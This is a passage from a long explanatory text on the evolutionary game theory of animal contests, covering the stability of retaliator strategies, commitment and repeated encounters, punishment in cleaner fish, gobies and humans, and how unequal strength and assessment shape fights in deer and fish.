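The simplest repair is to assume that retaliators do slightly better than doves even in peaceful contests. The retaliator then meets the first condition for an ESS, and any doves that arise by mutation become rarer. Zeeman reported that when he made the original game stable, the retaliator became a proper attractor, but a competing attractor, the mixture of hawks and bullies, also appeared. The repair therefore protects a peaceful population against drift but doesn't help a violent one become peaceful.

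The advantage also has to be large enough to offset what retaliators lose by fighting hawks. If hawks keep arriving and make up a share h of the population, each retaliator loses on average h(C − V)/2 more per contest than each dove. With V = 10, C = 50 and 1% hawks, that is 0.2 points, and a smaller peaceful advantage would not stop the doves from increasing.

When nobody attacks, retaliators seem at least as likely to be slightly worse off than doves as to be better off. Weapons take resources to grow, as Price knew from his deer, and an animal prepared to fight may have to stay alert. If this reduces their reproductive success even slightly, doves no longer need chance to spread. They replace retaliators steadily until hawks can invade, and in the three-strategy game the population ends with hawks and doves. Kleshnina and colleagues therefore call the game non-robust, meaning that small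 changes in its payoffs can alter how it behaves. A prediction that depends on retaliators and doves doing equally well is weak, since two kinds of animal will hardly ever have exactly equal reproductive success.

### Attacks that keep retaliation useful

A second repair relies on occasional attacks, which should give retaliators an advantage over doves, but only if the attackers retreat when retaliators fight back. In the three-strategy game, the only attackers are hawks, which don't retreat, so every attack favours doves.

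Retaliators have better prospects against doves with the 1973 strategies. In a population made up mainly of retaliators, a hawk earns 47.1 points less than a retaliator and a bully earns 17.1 less, so selection removes hawks about 2.8 times as fast as bullies. If mutation produces both equally often, there are about 2.8 bullies for every hawk at any moment. A retaliator does better than a dove against a bully, by nearly as much as it does worse against a hawk, so with more bullies than hawks, retaliators come out well ahead of doves. Selection removes prober-retaliators even more slowly than bullies, and their presence adds to the retaliators' advantage.

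Whether that advantage outweighs new dove mutations depends on how often each type arises. Once a population has almost eliminated bullies, attacks are rare, so selection only weakly maintains the ability to resist them.

Schuster and colleagues found one case in which attacks never die away. If the time lost in a peaceful contest outweighs the value of the object, two retaliators who display to the end both lose on average. A bully, which attacks but leaves if its opponent hits back, does better, so bullies persist. In their example, the object is worth 4, a full display reduces the two contestants' combined payoff by 6, and an injury reduces the injured animal's payoff by 10. The population settles at one third bullies and two thirds retaliators. Doves can't drift in because the bullies chase them off. This was the only case in their analysis where retaliators were safe from drift, but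 the population is far from peaceful, since five contests in nine involve a bully.

### Errors in behaviour

Occasional attacks also come from mistakes. An animal that usually displays may attack because it misreads its opponent or finds itself in unfamiliar surroundings. If retaliators deal with these attacks better than doves do, mistakes could give retaliators an advantage where the two would otherwise do equally well.

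In the model of Kleshnina and colleagues, errors have the opposite effect. At the highest error level, doves act as each of the three types a third of the time, and retaliators act as hawks a quarter of the time and as doves half the time. Learning then reduces all these errors together. Even when errors are too rare for hawks to take over completely, doves do better than retaliators, and the stable outcome is a mixture of hawks and doves. This remains true however small the errors become, and the line of peaceful mixtures reappears only when they are exactly zero.

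The reason is partly that a retaliator loses more than a dove when an opponent attacks by mistake. The dove runs away and loses the V/2 it would have earned in peace, while the retaliator fights and loses C/2. With V = 10 and C = 50, the dove loses 5 points and the retaliator loses 25. Doves in this model attack by mistake more often than retaliators do, which reduces the doves' advantage among retaliators but doesn't remove it.

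That result depends on assuming that an animal that attacks by mistake will fight to the end. In the 1973 simulation, the prober-retaliator also attacks at random, but it returns to harmless moves as soon as its opponent hits back. Retaliators do better than doves against such an opponent, because hitting back once ends the attack, while a dove that runs away gives up the prize. Errors can therefore either support or undermine retaliation, depending on whether the attacker stops when its opponent hits back.

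The outcome also depends on which players make the errors. In 2022, Kleshnina and colleagues revisited the game with microbes in mind. They modelled an environmental change that made hawks and doves switch at random among the three behaviours, and varied how often retaliators did the same. Hawks never exceeded half the population, but either doves or retaliators could come to dominate. Retaliators had their best chance when the disturbance was severe and they seldom switched behaviour themselves. They then avoided starting accidental fights with one another, while hawks and doves continued to have them.

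## Why it can pay to hit back: commitment, repeated encounters and punishment

Once a hawk attacks, the threat of retaliation has failed. With V = 10 and C = 50, the defender now averages −20 if it fights and 0 if it leaves. A defender that could work this out would leave, so an attacker that could foresee this would attack. Retaliation can therefore deter only if something makes the defender fight when leaving has the better payoff, or if fighting has benefits beyond the current contest.

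### Threats that are not worth carrying out

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such threats. A player's plan must be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. Whatever remains of the game after a given move is a *subgame*, and plans that pass the test are *subgame perfect*. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains the idea with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of 4 euros and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. If the proposer offers her 1 euro and she cares only about money, she accepts, because the alternative is nothing. She may have threatened to reject anything less than half, but a proposer who reasons backward from her final decision will ignore the threat.

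The retaliator of the three-strategy game fails this test against hawks, because when attacked it fights back for a payoff of −20 instead of retreating for a payoff of 0. A population of retaliators can still stay peaceful, but only because attacks are so rare that fighting back hardly ever lowers their payoffs.

Against bullies, the threat passes the test, because a bully leaves when its opponent fights back. A defender usually can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, so what matters is how common each kind is. Suppose that a share b of attackers are bullies, which give up the prize when the defender fights, and the rest are hawks. Fighting back then averages

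bV + (1 − b)(V − C)/2,

which is greater than zero when b exceeds (C − V)/(C + V). With V = 10 and C = 50, that is two thirds. If more than two attackers in three are bluffing, even an animal concerned only with the current contest should hit back.

### An inherited rule as a commitment

When most attackers are hawks, a retaliator needs some other reason to fight. In the 1973 simulation it has no such reason and just follows an inherited rule. Because it can't reconsider, an opponent can't exploit the fact that the retaliator would do better to leave.

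Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear deterrence, studied how people make themselves similarly unable to back down. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* follows Schelling in defining a *commitment* as a signal sent before the game that makes a certain later action more rewarding for the sender and makes the receiver more likely to expect it. For example, a driver speeding towards another car can commit himself to driving straight ahead by tearing off his steering wheel and throwing it out of the window, but this helps him only if the other driver sees it.

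Retaliators in the simulation are committed to hitting back but don't signal it, and their opponents have no expectations because every animal follows a fixed rule. Hawks become rare because they leave fewer offspring, not because they hold back out of fear, so this kind of deterrence takes generations to work. A hawk that arrives from a population of doves will attack the first retaliator it meets, and both will suffer.

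Animals that adjust their behaviour to their opponents can respond faster, but only if they can recognise a committed opponent. The uncontrollable rage that Maynard Smith and Price discussed would show commitment, because an enraged animal does not seem to be weighing what it could lose. Rage is a reliable sign, though, only if calm animals can't fake it.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether animals can honestly signal that they mean to fight. According to Leimar and McNamara, early theorists thought they couldn't, because an animal with little interest in the prize could send the same signal as a determined one. Magnus Enquist later showed that bluffing can be risky, since a bluffer may provoke a determined opponent. Birds tend to use stronger threats when they are more motivated, but they often exchange long sequences of different threats in no clear order, and no model explains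 these sequences in detail.

The target of a threat may also do better not to notice it. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) gives the example of *Polistes* wasps. Dominant females rarely leave the nest, so they may know little about what their subordinates could gain by leaving. A subordinate can't win concessions by threatening to leave if the dominant doesn't know that the subordinate would be better off elsewhere.

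People sometimes commit themselves to acts that would bring them no benefit. A kidnapper, for example, may have nothing to gain from killing a hostage once the family has refused to pay, so he has to convince them that he would do it anyway. Cant doubts that animals often make such commitments, and thinks that an animal that carries out a threat probably gains from doing so, immediately or later. Schelling called a threat a *warning* if the one making it would gain from carrying it out.

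Cant's view is more convincing where attacks are common. An inherited rule that loses an animal 20 points each time can survive if the animal follows it once in a thousand contests. If the animal follows it every week, natural selection will favour animals that leave, unless fighting brings some later benefit.

### Meeting the same opponent again

In the 1973 simulation, animals don't remember earlier contests. Many real animals live for years beside the same neighbours or in the same group, so a fight can change how an opponent behaves later.

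One can calculate how long a relationship must last for this to make retaliation worthwhile. The example is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular species. Suppose that an aggressor attacks a certain animal whenever they meet. After each encounter, there is a probability w that the two will meet again. The defender has two options:

- It can always give way. It then gets 0 from every encounter.
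- It can fight back once. It averages (V − C)/2 in that fight, and the aggressor learns to share, so every later encounter is worth V/2.

The expected number of later encounters is w + w² + w³ + ..., which equals w/(1 − w). Fighting back therefore pays when

(V − C)/2 + [w/(1 − w)] × V/2 > 0.

Multiplying by 2(1 − w) and simplifying gives

**w > 1 − V/C.**

With V = 10 and C = 50, w must exceed 0.8. At 0.8, the defender can expect four more encounters worth 5 points each, which exactly offset the 20 points it loses by fighting. At 0.9, it can expect nine more and ends up 25 points better off than if it had given way. At 0.5, it can expect only one more and ends up 15 points worse off.

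More dangerous weapons make the threat of retaliation more frightening but less believable, because fighting back becomes harder to justify. If C rises to 500, a hawk loses far more by attacking a retaliator, but the defender now needs 49 later encounters to recover its own loss, so w must exceed 0.98.

The condition depends on several favourable assumptions. The two animals must recognise each other, and both must survive the fight fit enough to keep competing. Future encounters must matter as much as the present one. The aggressor must learn from a single fight, even one it wins, and never forget. If it learned only half the time, and the defender gave way after a failed attempt, w would have to exceed 0.89. If it forgot after three encounters, fighting back would never benefit the defender, because three peaceful encounters are worth only 15 points.

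The assumption that the aggressor learns is the most doubtful, because a long relationship also gives the aggressor a reason to hold out. Suppose one more fight would make the defender give up for good. The aggressor would average −20 in that fight, instead of 5 from sharing, but would get 10 instead of 5 in every later encounter. The aggressor gains by holding out when w exceeds C/(V + C), or 0.83 with these values. Above that level, each animal would gain by outlasting the other, so animals that are likely to keep meeting can end up fighting repeatedly, or one can end up submitting.

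In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, *tit-for-tat* retaliates between encounters. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Leimar and McNamara point out that it is not an ESS, because a strategy that always cooperates does equally well among tit-for-tat players. Doves likewise do as well as retaliators in a population of retaliators. Theorists have found strategies that are stable when players sometimes make mistakes, but there is little firm evidence that animals other than humans cooperate in this way.

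### Punishment as a way of changing behaviour

The zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker applied similar reasoning to animal societies in 1995. Biologists had paid much attention to animals that return favours but little to those that return harm. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, summarise Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition of punishment in three steps. First, an individual lowers another's payoff. The harmed individual then accepts a temporary loss to harm the offender. Finally, the offender behaves better towards the individual it harmed, which more than makes up for that individual's temporary loss.

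The third step is to distinguish a *punisher* from the retaliator of 1973. A retaliator hits back during a fight, whether or not the opponent will remember it. A punisher may act after the contest is over and the prize is gone, and it benefits only if the offender behaves differently next time. Chancellor and Isbell (2008) therefore expect punishment to matter most in animals that live in groups, where the same individuals are likely to compete again. In these groups, subordinates periodically test whether they can challenge higher-ranking animals. Among red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of the chicken, dominant males periodically challenge other males that signal similarly high status, and so punish those whose signals exaggerate their rank.

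In Clutton-Brock and Parker's account, dominant animals use punishment to establish and keep their rank, and to stop subordinates from reducing the dominants' reproductive success. The punisher doesn't have to be in the right, even though the word "punishment" suggests justice. For example, a subordinate that takes food from a shared carcass may count as a cheat only because the dominant wanted the food.

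Dominant animals also lose less by punishing. If an animal loses k points by punishing and gains g points in every later encounter, punishing is worthwhile when w/(1 − w) exceeds k/g. In the case worked out above, a defender that has to fight an equal loses 20 points to gain 5 per encounter. A large animal that can chase off a small one might lose only 1 point for the same gain, and then w needs to exceed only 0.17. Clutton-Brock and Parker included the risk of retaliation in their model, and *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* concludes that punishment should evolve more easily under a strong dominance hierarchy, where the victim is unlikely to strike back.

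*Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* adds that dominant animals have the most to gain, because they control the group's food and do much or all of its breeding. They are also usually the ones that punish.

This complicates the argument that retaliation produces restraint. If a dominant animal attacks a subordinate until it stops competing for food, the two may rarely fight again, but the dominant then takes all the food each time, as a hawk does against a dove in the Hawk-Dove game. A group that rarely fights may therefore contain equals that deter one another, or subordinates that have given up competing.

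### Evidence from cleaner fish

Some of the best experimental evidence that punishment changes behaviour comes from the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish. Cleaners prefer to eat their clients' mucus, but a client that loses mucus often swims away. A male and a female sometimes clean a client together. If the female takes mucus and the client leaves, the male loses his meal too, and he often chases her.

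In 2010 Raihani, Grutter and Bshary tested whether the chasing benefits the male (*Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*). They trained eight pairs to feed from acrylic plates that stood in for clients. Each plate held fish flakes and prawn, and the fish preferred the prawn. When a fish ate prawn, which counted as cheating, the experimenters immediately removed the plate. Sixty seconds later they offered the pair a second one.

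After a male had chased his partner, she was less likely to eat prawn from the second plate and ate more flakes for each piece of prawn, so the male got more food. When a partition prevented the male from chasing, females cheated as often as before and males gained nothing. The improvements after chasing were all statistically significant (P values from 0.008 to 0.03). The lack of improvement behind the partition is weaker evidence, because an experiment with eight pairs can easily miss a small effect.

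In a larger experiment, chasing deterred cheating only briefly. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, paired each of 24 females with her usual partner and with a strange male about his size. Strange males were more aggressive, and females cooperated more with them. Among 269 cases of cheating, females that were chased more harshly were less likely to cheat again one minute later. But in 509 cases, there was no sign of an effect after 30 to 60 minutes.

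So the effect of the punishment fades within the hour, whereas the aggressor in the calculation above never forgets. A chase may still be worthwhile, because it involves little effort or risk for the male and the pair may soon have another client. Such a brief effect would not justify a fight that risked serious injury.

Males were also larger than their partners, averaging 8.2 centimetres to the females' 7.0. One female who was only half a centimetre shorter than her new partner immediately became dominant over him. In this species the largest female can become male, and males were more aggressive towards females closer to their own size. Some chasing may therefore serve to suppress a future rival, regardless of what the female has just eaten.

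A later study, *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, makes it less clear what the males respond to. In its experiments, barriers sometimes hid the female from the male while she fed. In the first experiment, males punished cheating females whether or not they could see the cheating. In the second, males punished more when the female chose to feed out of sight. They may have been responding to how the female behaved afterwards.

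### Why biologists disagree about how common it is

Reviews differ widely on how often animals punish. Raihani and Bshary find documented cases in only a few species, including cleaner fish, their clients, and vervet monkeys. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes punishment by the injured party as apparently common in many species.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Human and nonhuman norms* counts any negative response to a violation as punishment, including showing displeasure or withdrawing from the offender. Raihani and Bshary count only acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least temporarily, and later benefit it by changing the target's behaviour. Few field studies have measured both the initial loss and the later benefit. Some biologists prefer the term *harassment* for attacks that have an immediate effect but no demonstrated lasting one, and that term could arguably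 cover the cleaner fish too.

Biologists do not always find punishment where one might expect it. Female house mice sometimes raise their young together, and a female that nurses less leaves more of the work to her partner. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females did not punish these "lazy" partners.

The results for cichlid fish are mixed. In the African species *Neolamprologus pulcher*, subordinate fish help a breeding pair raise its young, and some biologists think they do this to avoid expulsion. Cant describes a field experiment in which researchers removed helpers for four to six hours. Breeders attacked or evicted some of the returning helpers, and those that stayed worked harder afterwards. But the removal may also have disturbed relationships, which could explain the attacks. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment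 for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, separated the two explanations by preventing helpers from doing one or both of two tasks. Whether the breeders punished a helper depended on which task it had failed to do.

### Threats that nobody sees

Counting observed punishments could greatly underestimate the influence of punishment. Cant argues that the most effective threats are those that animals rarely carry out, because other animals avoid triggering them. To find such a threat, an experimenter has to make an animal do what the threat deters.

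One coral-dwelling goby, a small fish, lives in groups where the largest fish breed and the others queue by size, each somewhat smaller than the one ahead. Evictions are rare in nature. When researchers put two fish of very different sizes together in the laboratory, the larger one tolerated the smaller. It drove the smaller one out when the difference in size was less than the minimum found in natural groups. A second study found that subordinates stop feeding as they approach the size at which eviction becomes likely, in order to avoid it.

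The prospect of eviction is a warning in Schelling's sense, because the larger fish has good reason to carry it out. In the experiment, dominant gobies that shared a home with the largest subordinates were often evicted themselves. Raihani and Bshary note that biologists had not counted this case as punishment, because the dominant benefits from removing a rival even if no other fish learns anything. That benefit helps deterrence, since the dominant needs no commitment to make the warning credible.

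*Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* describes a simple model of such a threat. A subordinate animal claims a share of a resource, and a dominant one sees the claim and can harm the subordinate if it is too large. The limit depends on what the dominant would get by ending the relationship. Suppose the two can produce a surplus worth 10 points together, and the dominant could get 4 points by evicting the subordinate. The dominant should then tolerate claims of up to 6. A subordinate that claims 5.9 keeps it, while one that claims 6.1 loses everything except what it can find elsewhere. Cant compares this sudden loss to a cliff edge, and animals should keep their claims safely below the limit.

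The threat of eviction doesn't deter subordinates in every species. Dominant female banded mongooses evict subordinates that breed, but the subordinates show no sign of holding back to avoid it. Their eviction is often temporary, and a pregnant female can return if she aborts her litter. By contrast, a goby that has grown can't easily shrink again, and adult gobies don't seem to move between groups. The mongooses also sometimes evict females that aren't breeding, which gives a subordinate less reason to hold back.

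Cant concludes that a threat works best when the penalty is severe and hard to reverse, when it reliably falls on the offender, and when both sides know what will trigger it. Punishing the right animal is easiest between two individuals, or in a queue where each animal watches the one directly below it. Cant acknowledges that clear evidence of effective hidden threats is scarce, partly because few studies could have detected them.

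### What bystanders learn from a fight

Punishment might also benefit the punisher by influencing onlookers. If a whole group sees an animal hit back, a single fight may deter many future attackers. Raihani and Bshary describe a laboratory game in which people could punish partners who had refused to help them. Players punished more when future partners would hear about it, and those partners were more helpful to players with a reputation for punishing.

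Bystanders in animal groups may also notice who won a contest. Rufus Johnstone of the University of Cambridge added this to the hawk-dove game in 2001. His *eavesdropper* watches other animals' contests and plays dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost.

One might expect eavesdropping to reduce violence, since eavesdroppers avoid opponents that have just won. Johnstone found the opposite. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, restate his model and give formulas for the stable mixture. With V = 10 and C = 50, they lead to the following values:

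| | without eavesdroppers | with eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 20% | 20% |
| Doves | 80% | 31% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 49% |
| How often an average animal plays hawk | 20% | 45% |
| Contests that become dangerous fights | 4% | 12% |
| Average payoff | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The share of hawks doesn't change. Eavesdroppers replace most of the doves, and they play hawk half the time because half of all animals lost their last contest. Dangerous fights become three times as frequent and the average payoff falls by half, even though eavesdroppers avoid many fights. In total, 12% of contests are dangerous, compared with 20% if animals played hawk 45% of the time without regard to their opponents.

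Hawks also benefit from being watched, because eavesdroppers give way without a fight to a hawk that won its last contest, and a hawk in this population has done so 87% of the time. This justifies more aggression, since a winner's reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource", as Johnstone puts it in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*.

Johnstone's model contains no retaliators, but it suggests a problem for them. Half the animals that hit back at an equally strong opponent lose, and an audience that remembers only the result will treat the losers as easy targets. An audience can make retaliation more rewarding only if it remembers that an animal fought back, even when that animal lost.

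The result also depends on all animals being equally strong, so that winning is not evidence of fighting ability. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt let strength vary, and their model predicts that eavesdropping makes dangerous fights less frequent. Baker and colleagues found that when opponents are very often close relatives, doves take over and there are no fights to observe.

### Who pays to punish on another's behalf

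An animal too weak to punish its attacker might still be safe if others punished the attacker instead. But they would have to spend energy and risk injury mostly for the victim's benefit.

Economists study this problem with *public good* games. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* describes a version in which six players receive $10 each and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with $30. If one player keeps his money while the other five contribute, he ends up with $35 and they end up with $25 each. In a second stage, players can pay a fee to fine one another, and the experimenter keeps both the fees and the fines.

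A player interested only in money would never pay to fine another player, but many people do. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions fell from round to round when players could not fine each other and rose to almost 100% when they could. This happened even when players never met the same person twice, so that only strangers could benefit from an offender's better behaviour.

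Sigmund explains why such punishment is hard to account for by evolution. A few punishers among many cheats would ruin themselves by punishing nearly everyone, while each cheat would barely be harmed. If punishers are already common, cheats can't invade, but individuals that contribute and never punish can. They do as well as punishers while nobody cheats, and better whenever a few cheats appear, because they avoid the losses that come with punishing. They eventually become so numerous that cheating is advantageous again. Doves undermine a population of retaliators in much the same way.

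Punishing those who fail to punish only repeats the problem, because someone then has to punish those who fail to do *that*. Sigmund considers a more promising solution, in which individuals can decline to take part in the joint effort. If cheats take over, most individuals stay out, and cheats gain little. Cooperation can then restart in small groups, and punishers dominate most of the time.

Animals that punish on another's behalf often gain something themselves. The male cleaner fish punishes a female for biting a client because he has lost his own meal. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female marks a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then seize and hold the challenger. According to Cant, this gives challengers much more to lose and helps keep the hierarchy stable. Chimpanzees punish those that steal from them, but *Human and nonhuman norms* reports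 that researchers could not get them to punish thieves on behalf of others. Bystanders could have collapsed a tray so that the thief lost the stolen food, but they didn't. Chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques reportedly break up fights between others, but this may stop a fight without punishing anyone.

Punishment on others' behalf can also survive if the punishers are cheats. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* cites examples of such punishers among ants and social wasps. A cheat gains by punishing other cheats because this leaves more cooperators for it to exploit. The group as a whole may then cooperate, although the punishers are exempt from the rules they enforce.

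### When the punished strike back

In all these accounts, the case for punishment is weaker if its targets can retaliate. The aggressor in the repeated-encounter example learns to stop attacking, but it might instead attack again to teach the defender not to resist.

Many of the best-known experiments with people prevent players from taking revenge on those who punish them. Raihani and Bshary point out that most studies in which punishment seems to increase cooperation either mix up the groups after every round or hide who did the punishing. When players can identify the punisher, they often take revenge instead of cooperating. The group may then earn less in total than if nobody had been able to punish.

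Even the improvement in cooperation may come from people's tendency to cooperate with those who cooperate with them, rather than from punishment. In several two-player experiments, cheats became more cooperative when their partner had cooperated, and punishment had no additional effect once the researchers took this into account.

Experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people punish mainly to teach. In several, people punished most in the last round, when there was no future behaviour left to change. In another, a player could steal from a partner. Victims lost the same amount in every condition, but they were likely to punish mainly when the thief ended up richer than they were. Raihani and Bshary suggest that punishment is partly a form of competition. If it harms a rival more than it harms the punisher, and the two compete mainly with each other, it can benefit the punisher even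 if the rival learns nothing. This would make threats of punishment easier to believe, but it would also give individuals a reason to harm rivals that had done nothing wrong. In some societies, people punish cooperators almost as often as cheats.

The same difficulty arises in evolutionary models. Most models in which costly punishment evolves leave out revenge. Marco Janssen and Clint Bushman added it in a 2008 simulation, available as *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation* (Janssen 2013). With revenge included, neither cooperation nor punishment on behalf of the group evolved in larger populations.

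In these models, retaliation protects cheats from punishers, whereas in the 1973 simulation it protected peaceful animals from hawks. Hitting back makes any attack riskier, including one meant to enforce restraint, so it discourages aggression only where most attackers are aggressors rather than punishers. Punishers can avoid retaliation if their targets are too weak to strike back, as most female cleaner fish are, but those targets are also too weak to deter attacks on themselves.

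## Unequal strength: when the weaker side's retaliation stops deterring

All the animals in the 1973 simulation fight equally well, so an attacker that provokes a retaliator has roughly an even chance of getting hurt. Real rivals differ in size, age, health and weapons. An attacker that is likely to win has less to fear from a counterattack, and its victim has less reason to attempt one.

### A larger animal meets a smaller one

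Maynard Smith and Parker analysed this case in 1976. In their model, one animal is larger than the other and wins an escalated fight with probability x, which is more than one half. Both animals know which of them is larger. If both escalate,

- the larger averages xV − (1 − x)C;
- the smaller averages (1 − x)V − xC.

Suppose that larger animals always escalate. A smaller animal gets 0 if it retreats, so it should retreat whenever its average from fighting is below zero. Setting (1 − x)V − xC < 0 and rearranging gives

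**C/V > (1 − x)/x.**

Since x is more than one half, the right-hand side is always less than 1. The smaller animal should therefore give way whenever the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize, even if its disadvantage is slight. With V = 10 and C = 50, an animal that wins one fight in five would average −38 per fight. The value of x matters only when the prize is worth more than the loss from an injury. If the prize rose to 100, the smaller animal should fight unless its opponent won more than two thirds of the fights.

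When both animals know which is larger, the larger one takes the prize without a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker proved that no strategy of escalating at random can be stable in this case, so the familiar mixture of hawks and doves disappears.

### When the stronger animal gives way

The opposite rule, under which smaller animals always escalate and larger ones always retreat, can also be stable. A larger animal that stood its ground would average xV − (1 − x)C, which is negative when C/V > x/(1 − x). With V = 10 and C = 50, this is true as long as the larger animal wins fewer than five fights in six. If it wins four in five, it gains an average of 8 points per fight from victories and loses 10 from defeats, so it does better to retreat.

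Maynard Smith and Parker called this outcome "paradoxical" and doubted that it occurs in nature, partly because a population is unlikely to evolve towards it. In a population where every animal escalates in a fifth of its contests, whatever its size, and the larger animal wins four fights in five, displaying earns an average of 4 points against any opponent. Escalating earns an average of 7.6 against smaller opponents and 0.4 against larger ones. Mutants that escalate only when they are larger will therefore spread, and those that escalate only when they are smaller will die out.

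Errors of judgement also affect which rules can be stable. In a second model, half the animals are large and half are small, and each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size. A third of these judgements are wrong, though no animal mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one or the reverse. The paradoxical rule is never stable if large animals always beat small ones, but if they win only two thirds of these fights, it is stable when C is between about 2.3 and 18 times V.

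The sensible rule still works well when animals sometimes misjudge size. With V = 10 and C = 50, the stable strategy is to escalate only against an opponent that looks smaller. Fights break out when two animals of equal size each judge the other to be smaller, which happens in 1.4% of all contests. In the hawk-dove game between equals, fights break out in 4% of contests.

### How strong an attacker has to be

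These models are about when a weak animal should give way, but a retaliator always hits back. The following calculation, an illustration based on the three-strategy game, shows how strong an attacker must be to profit from attacking a retaliator.

If the attacker displays, the two share the resource and it averages V/2. If it attacks, the retaliator fights back and the attacker averages xV − (1 − x)C. Attacking is better when

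**x > (C + V/2)/(C + V).**

If C equals V, the attacker must win more than 75% of its fights to do better by attacking than by sharing. With V = 10 and C = 50, it must win more than about 92%. An attacker that wins four fights in five would then average −2 by attacking, compared with 5 by sharing. A retaliator can therefore deter much stronger opponents, as long as its weapons are dangerous and it uses them.

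The calculation assumes that a strong attacker loses as much from a defeat as any other contestant would. If weak opponents inflict only minor wounds, the attacker's C is smaller. An attacker that lost 10 points in a defeat instead of 50 would need to win only 75% of its fights.

The greater difficulty is that the weak animal suffers most when it carries out its threat. Hitting back can be worthwhile between equals if they meet often enough, but a weaker defender needs more later encounters. If it has one chance in five of winning, it loses an average of 38 points in the fight and needs more than 7.6 later encounters worth 5 points each to recover the loss. The required probability of meeting again rises from 0.80 for equals to 0.88.

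| Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's average from the fight | Defender's average from the fight | Fighting back pays if the chance of meeting again exceeds | Holding out pays the attacker if that chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −20 | −20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | −2 | −38 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 4 | −44 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 7 | −47 | 0.90 | 0 |

The fourth column assumes that one fight teaches the attacker to share. The values in that column rise only slowly, because even a defender certain to lose would lose no more than 50 points. The last column shows why the assumption becomes less plausible as the attacker gets stronger. It gives the point at which an attacker would gain by fighting once more, if that fight made the defender give up for good. When the attacker wins four fights in five, it needs a much shorter relationship to justify holding out than the defender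 needs to justify hitting back, so the attacker would gain by breaking the defender's resistance in any relationship long enough to make that resistance worthwhile.

A weak retaliator is safer if attackers can't tell that it is weak. An attacker of average strength that picks opponents at random wins only about half its fights, and with V = 10 and C = 50 it averages −20 against retaliators. The risk of meeting a strong retaliator therefore protects weak ones too.

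### Finding out who is stronger

In 1974 Geoffrey Parker proposed that harmless displays evolve to reveal which animal would win a dangerous fight. According to Leimar and McNamara, he accepted the retaliator strategy but saw the pushing and roaring before a fight as a way of measuring the opponent. Most contests should end when one animal finds it is weaker. Dangerous fights should occur mainly between animals so evenly matched that display doesn't show which is stronger.

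Assessing an opponent takes time and may cause injury. Maynard Smith and Parker gave an example in which two animals fight in rounds, like rams butting heads, for a prize worth 10 points. The loser of the first round loses 1 point, and the loss doubles with each round. If the stronger animal wins every round, the loser of the first round must be the weaker one and should leave at once. If the stronger wins 70% to 80% of rounds, an animal should stay until it loses the third round. Between equals, a defeat carries no information, and in the stable population 72% of animals are prepared to continue until they lose the fourth round.

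Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed this idea in 1983 into the *sequential assessment game*. Each exchange gives both animals an imprecise reading of their relative strength, and they combine these readings much as a statistician averages repeated measurements. An animal gives up when it is confident enough that it is the weaker one. Small differences take more exchanges to detect, so evenly matched animals should have the longest fights. Later versions allow several kinds of behaviour, and predict that animals start with displays that involve little effort or risk but reveal little about strength, then move on to more demanding or dangerous behaviour that reveals more if the contest remains undecided.

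The small cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* fits these predictions fairly well. In *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, Enquist and Jakobsson (1986) paired fish of different weights. The closer they were in weight, the longer they fought and the more likely they were to go from tail beating to mouth wrestling.

Funnel-web spiders give more direct evidence that animals respond to a sign of strength. Two spiders competing for a web vibrate it, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter one retreats. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, describes how gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner, though the weight presumably doesn't help it fight.

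Red deer are the best-known case. Before fighting, stags roar at each other in turn and may then walk side by side. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* reports that roaring contests settle about half of their disputes. Stags respond more strongly to recorded roars whose resonances suggest a large body. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)* found no clear effect of the roar's pitch, although its experiments involved few animals.

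Antlers seem to be a poorer guide to a stag's strength. Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The Functions of Antlers*, found no firm evidence that stags judge each other by antler size. A stag loses condition during the mating season while his antlers stay the same size, so his roaring reflects his current strength better. Clutton-Brock also suggested an answer to Price's question of why no deer has evolved a single forward-pointing spike. Such a spike might injure opponents more effectively, but it wouldn't protect its owner's head and neck or hold an opponent firmly. A stag has to win many fights in his life to breed successfully, so defence probably matters as much as attack.

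Animals still get hurt in these contests, even when they assess their rivals. On the Scottish island of Rhum, up to 6% of stags suffer a permanent injury each mating season, and about a quarter show some damage, including broken antlers. Even among mule deer, which Maynard Smith and Price had cited for their restraint, the biologist Valerius Geist found that four of 21 mature bucks (19%) were wounded in one season. But Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979), in *The logical stag*, found that stags tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat, and fight most often and most fiercely when they have most to gain.

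### Looking stronger than one is

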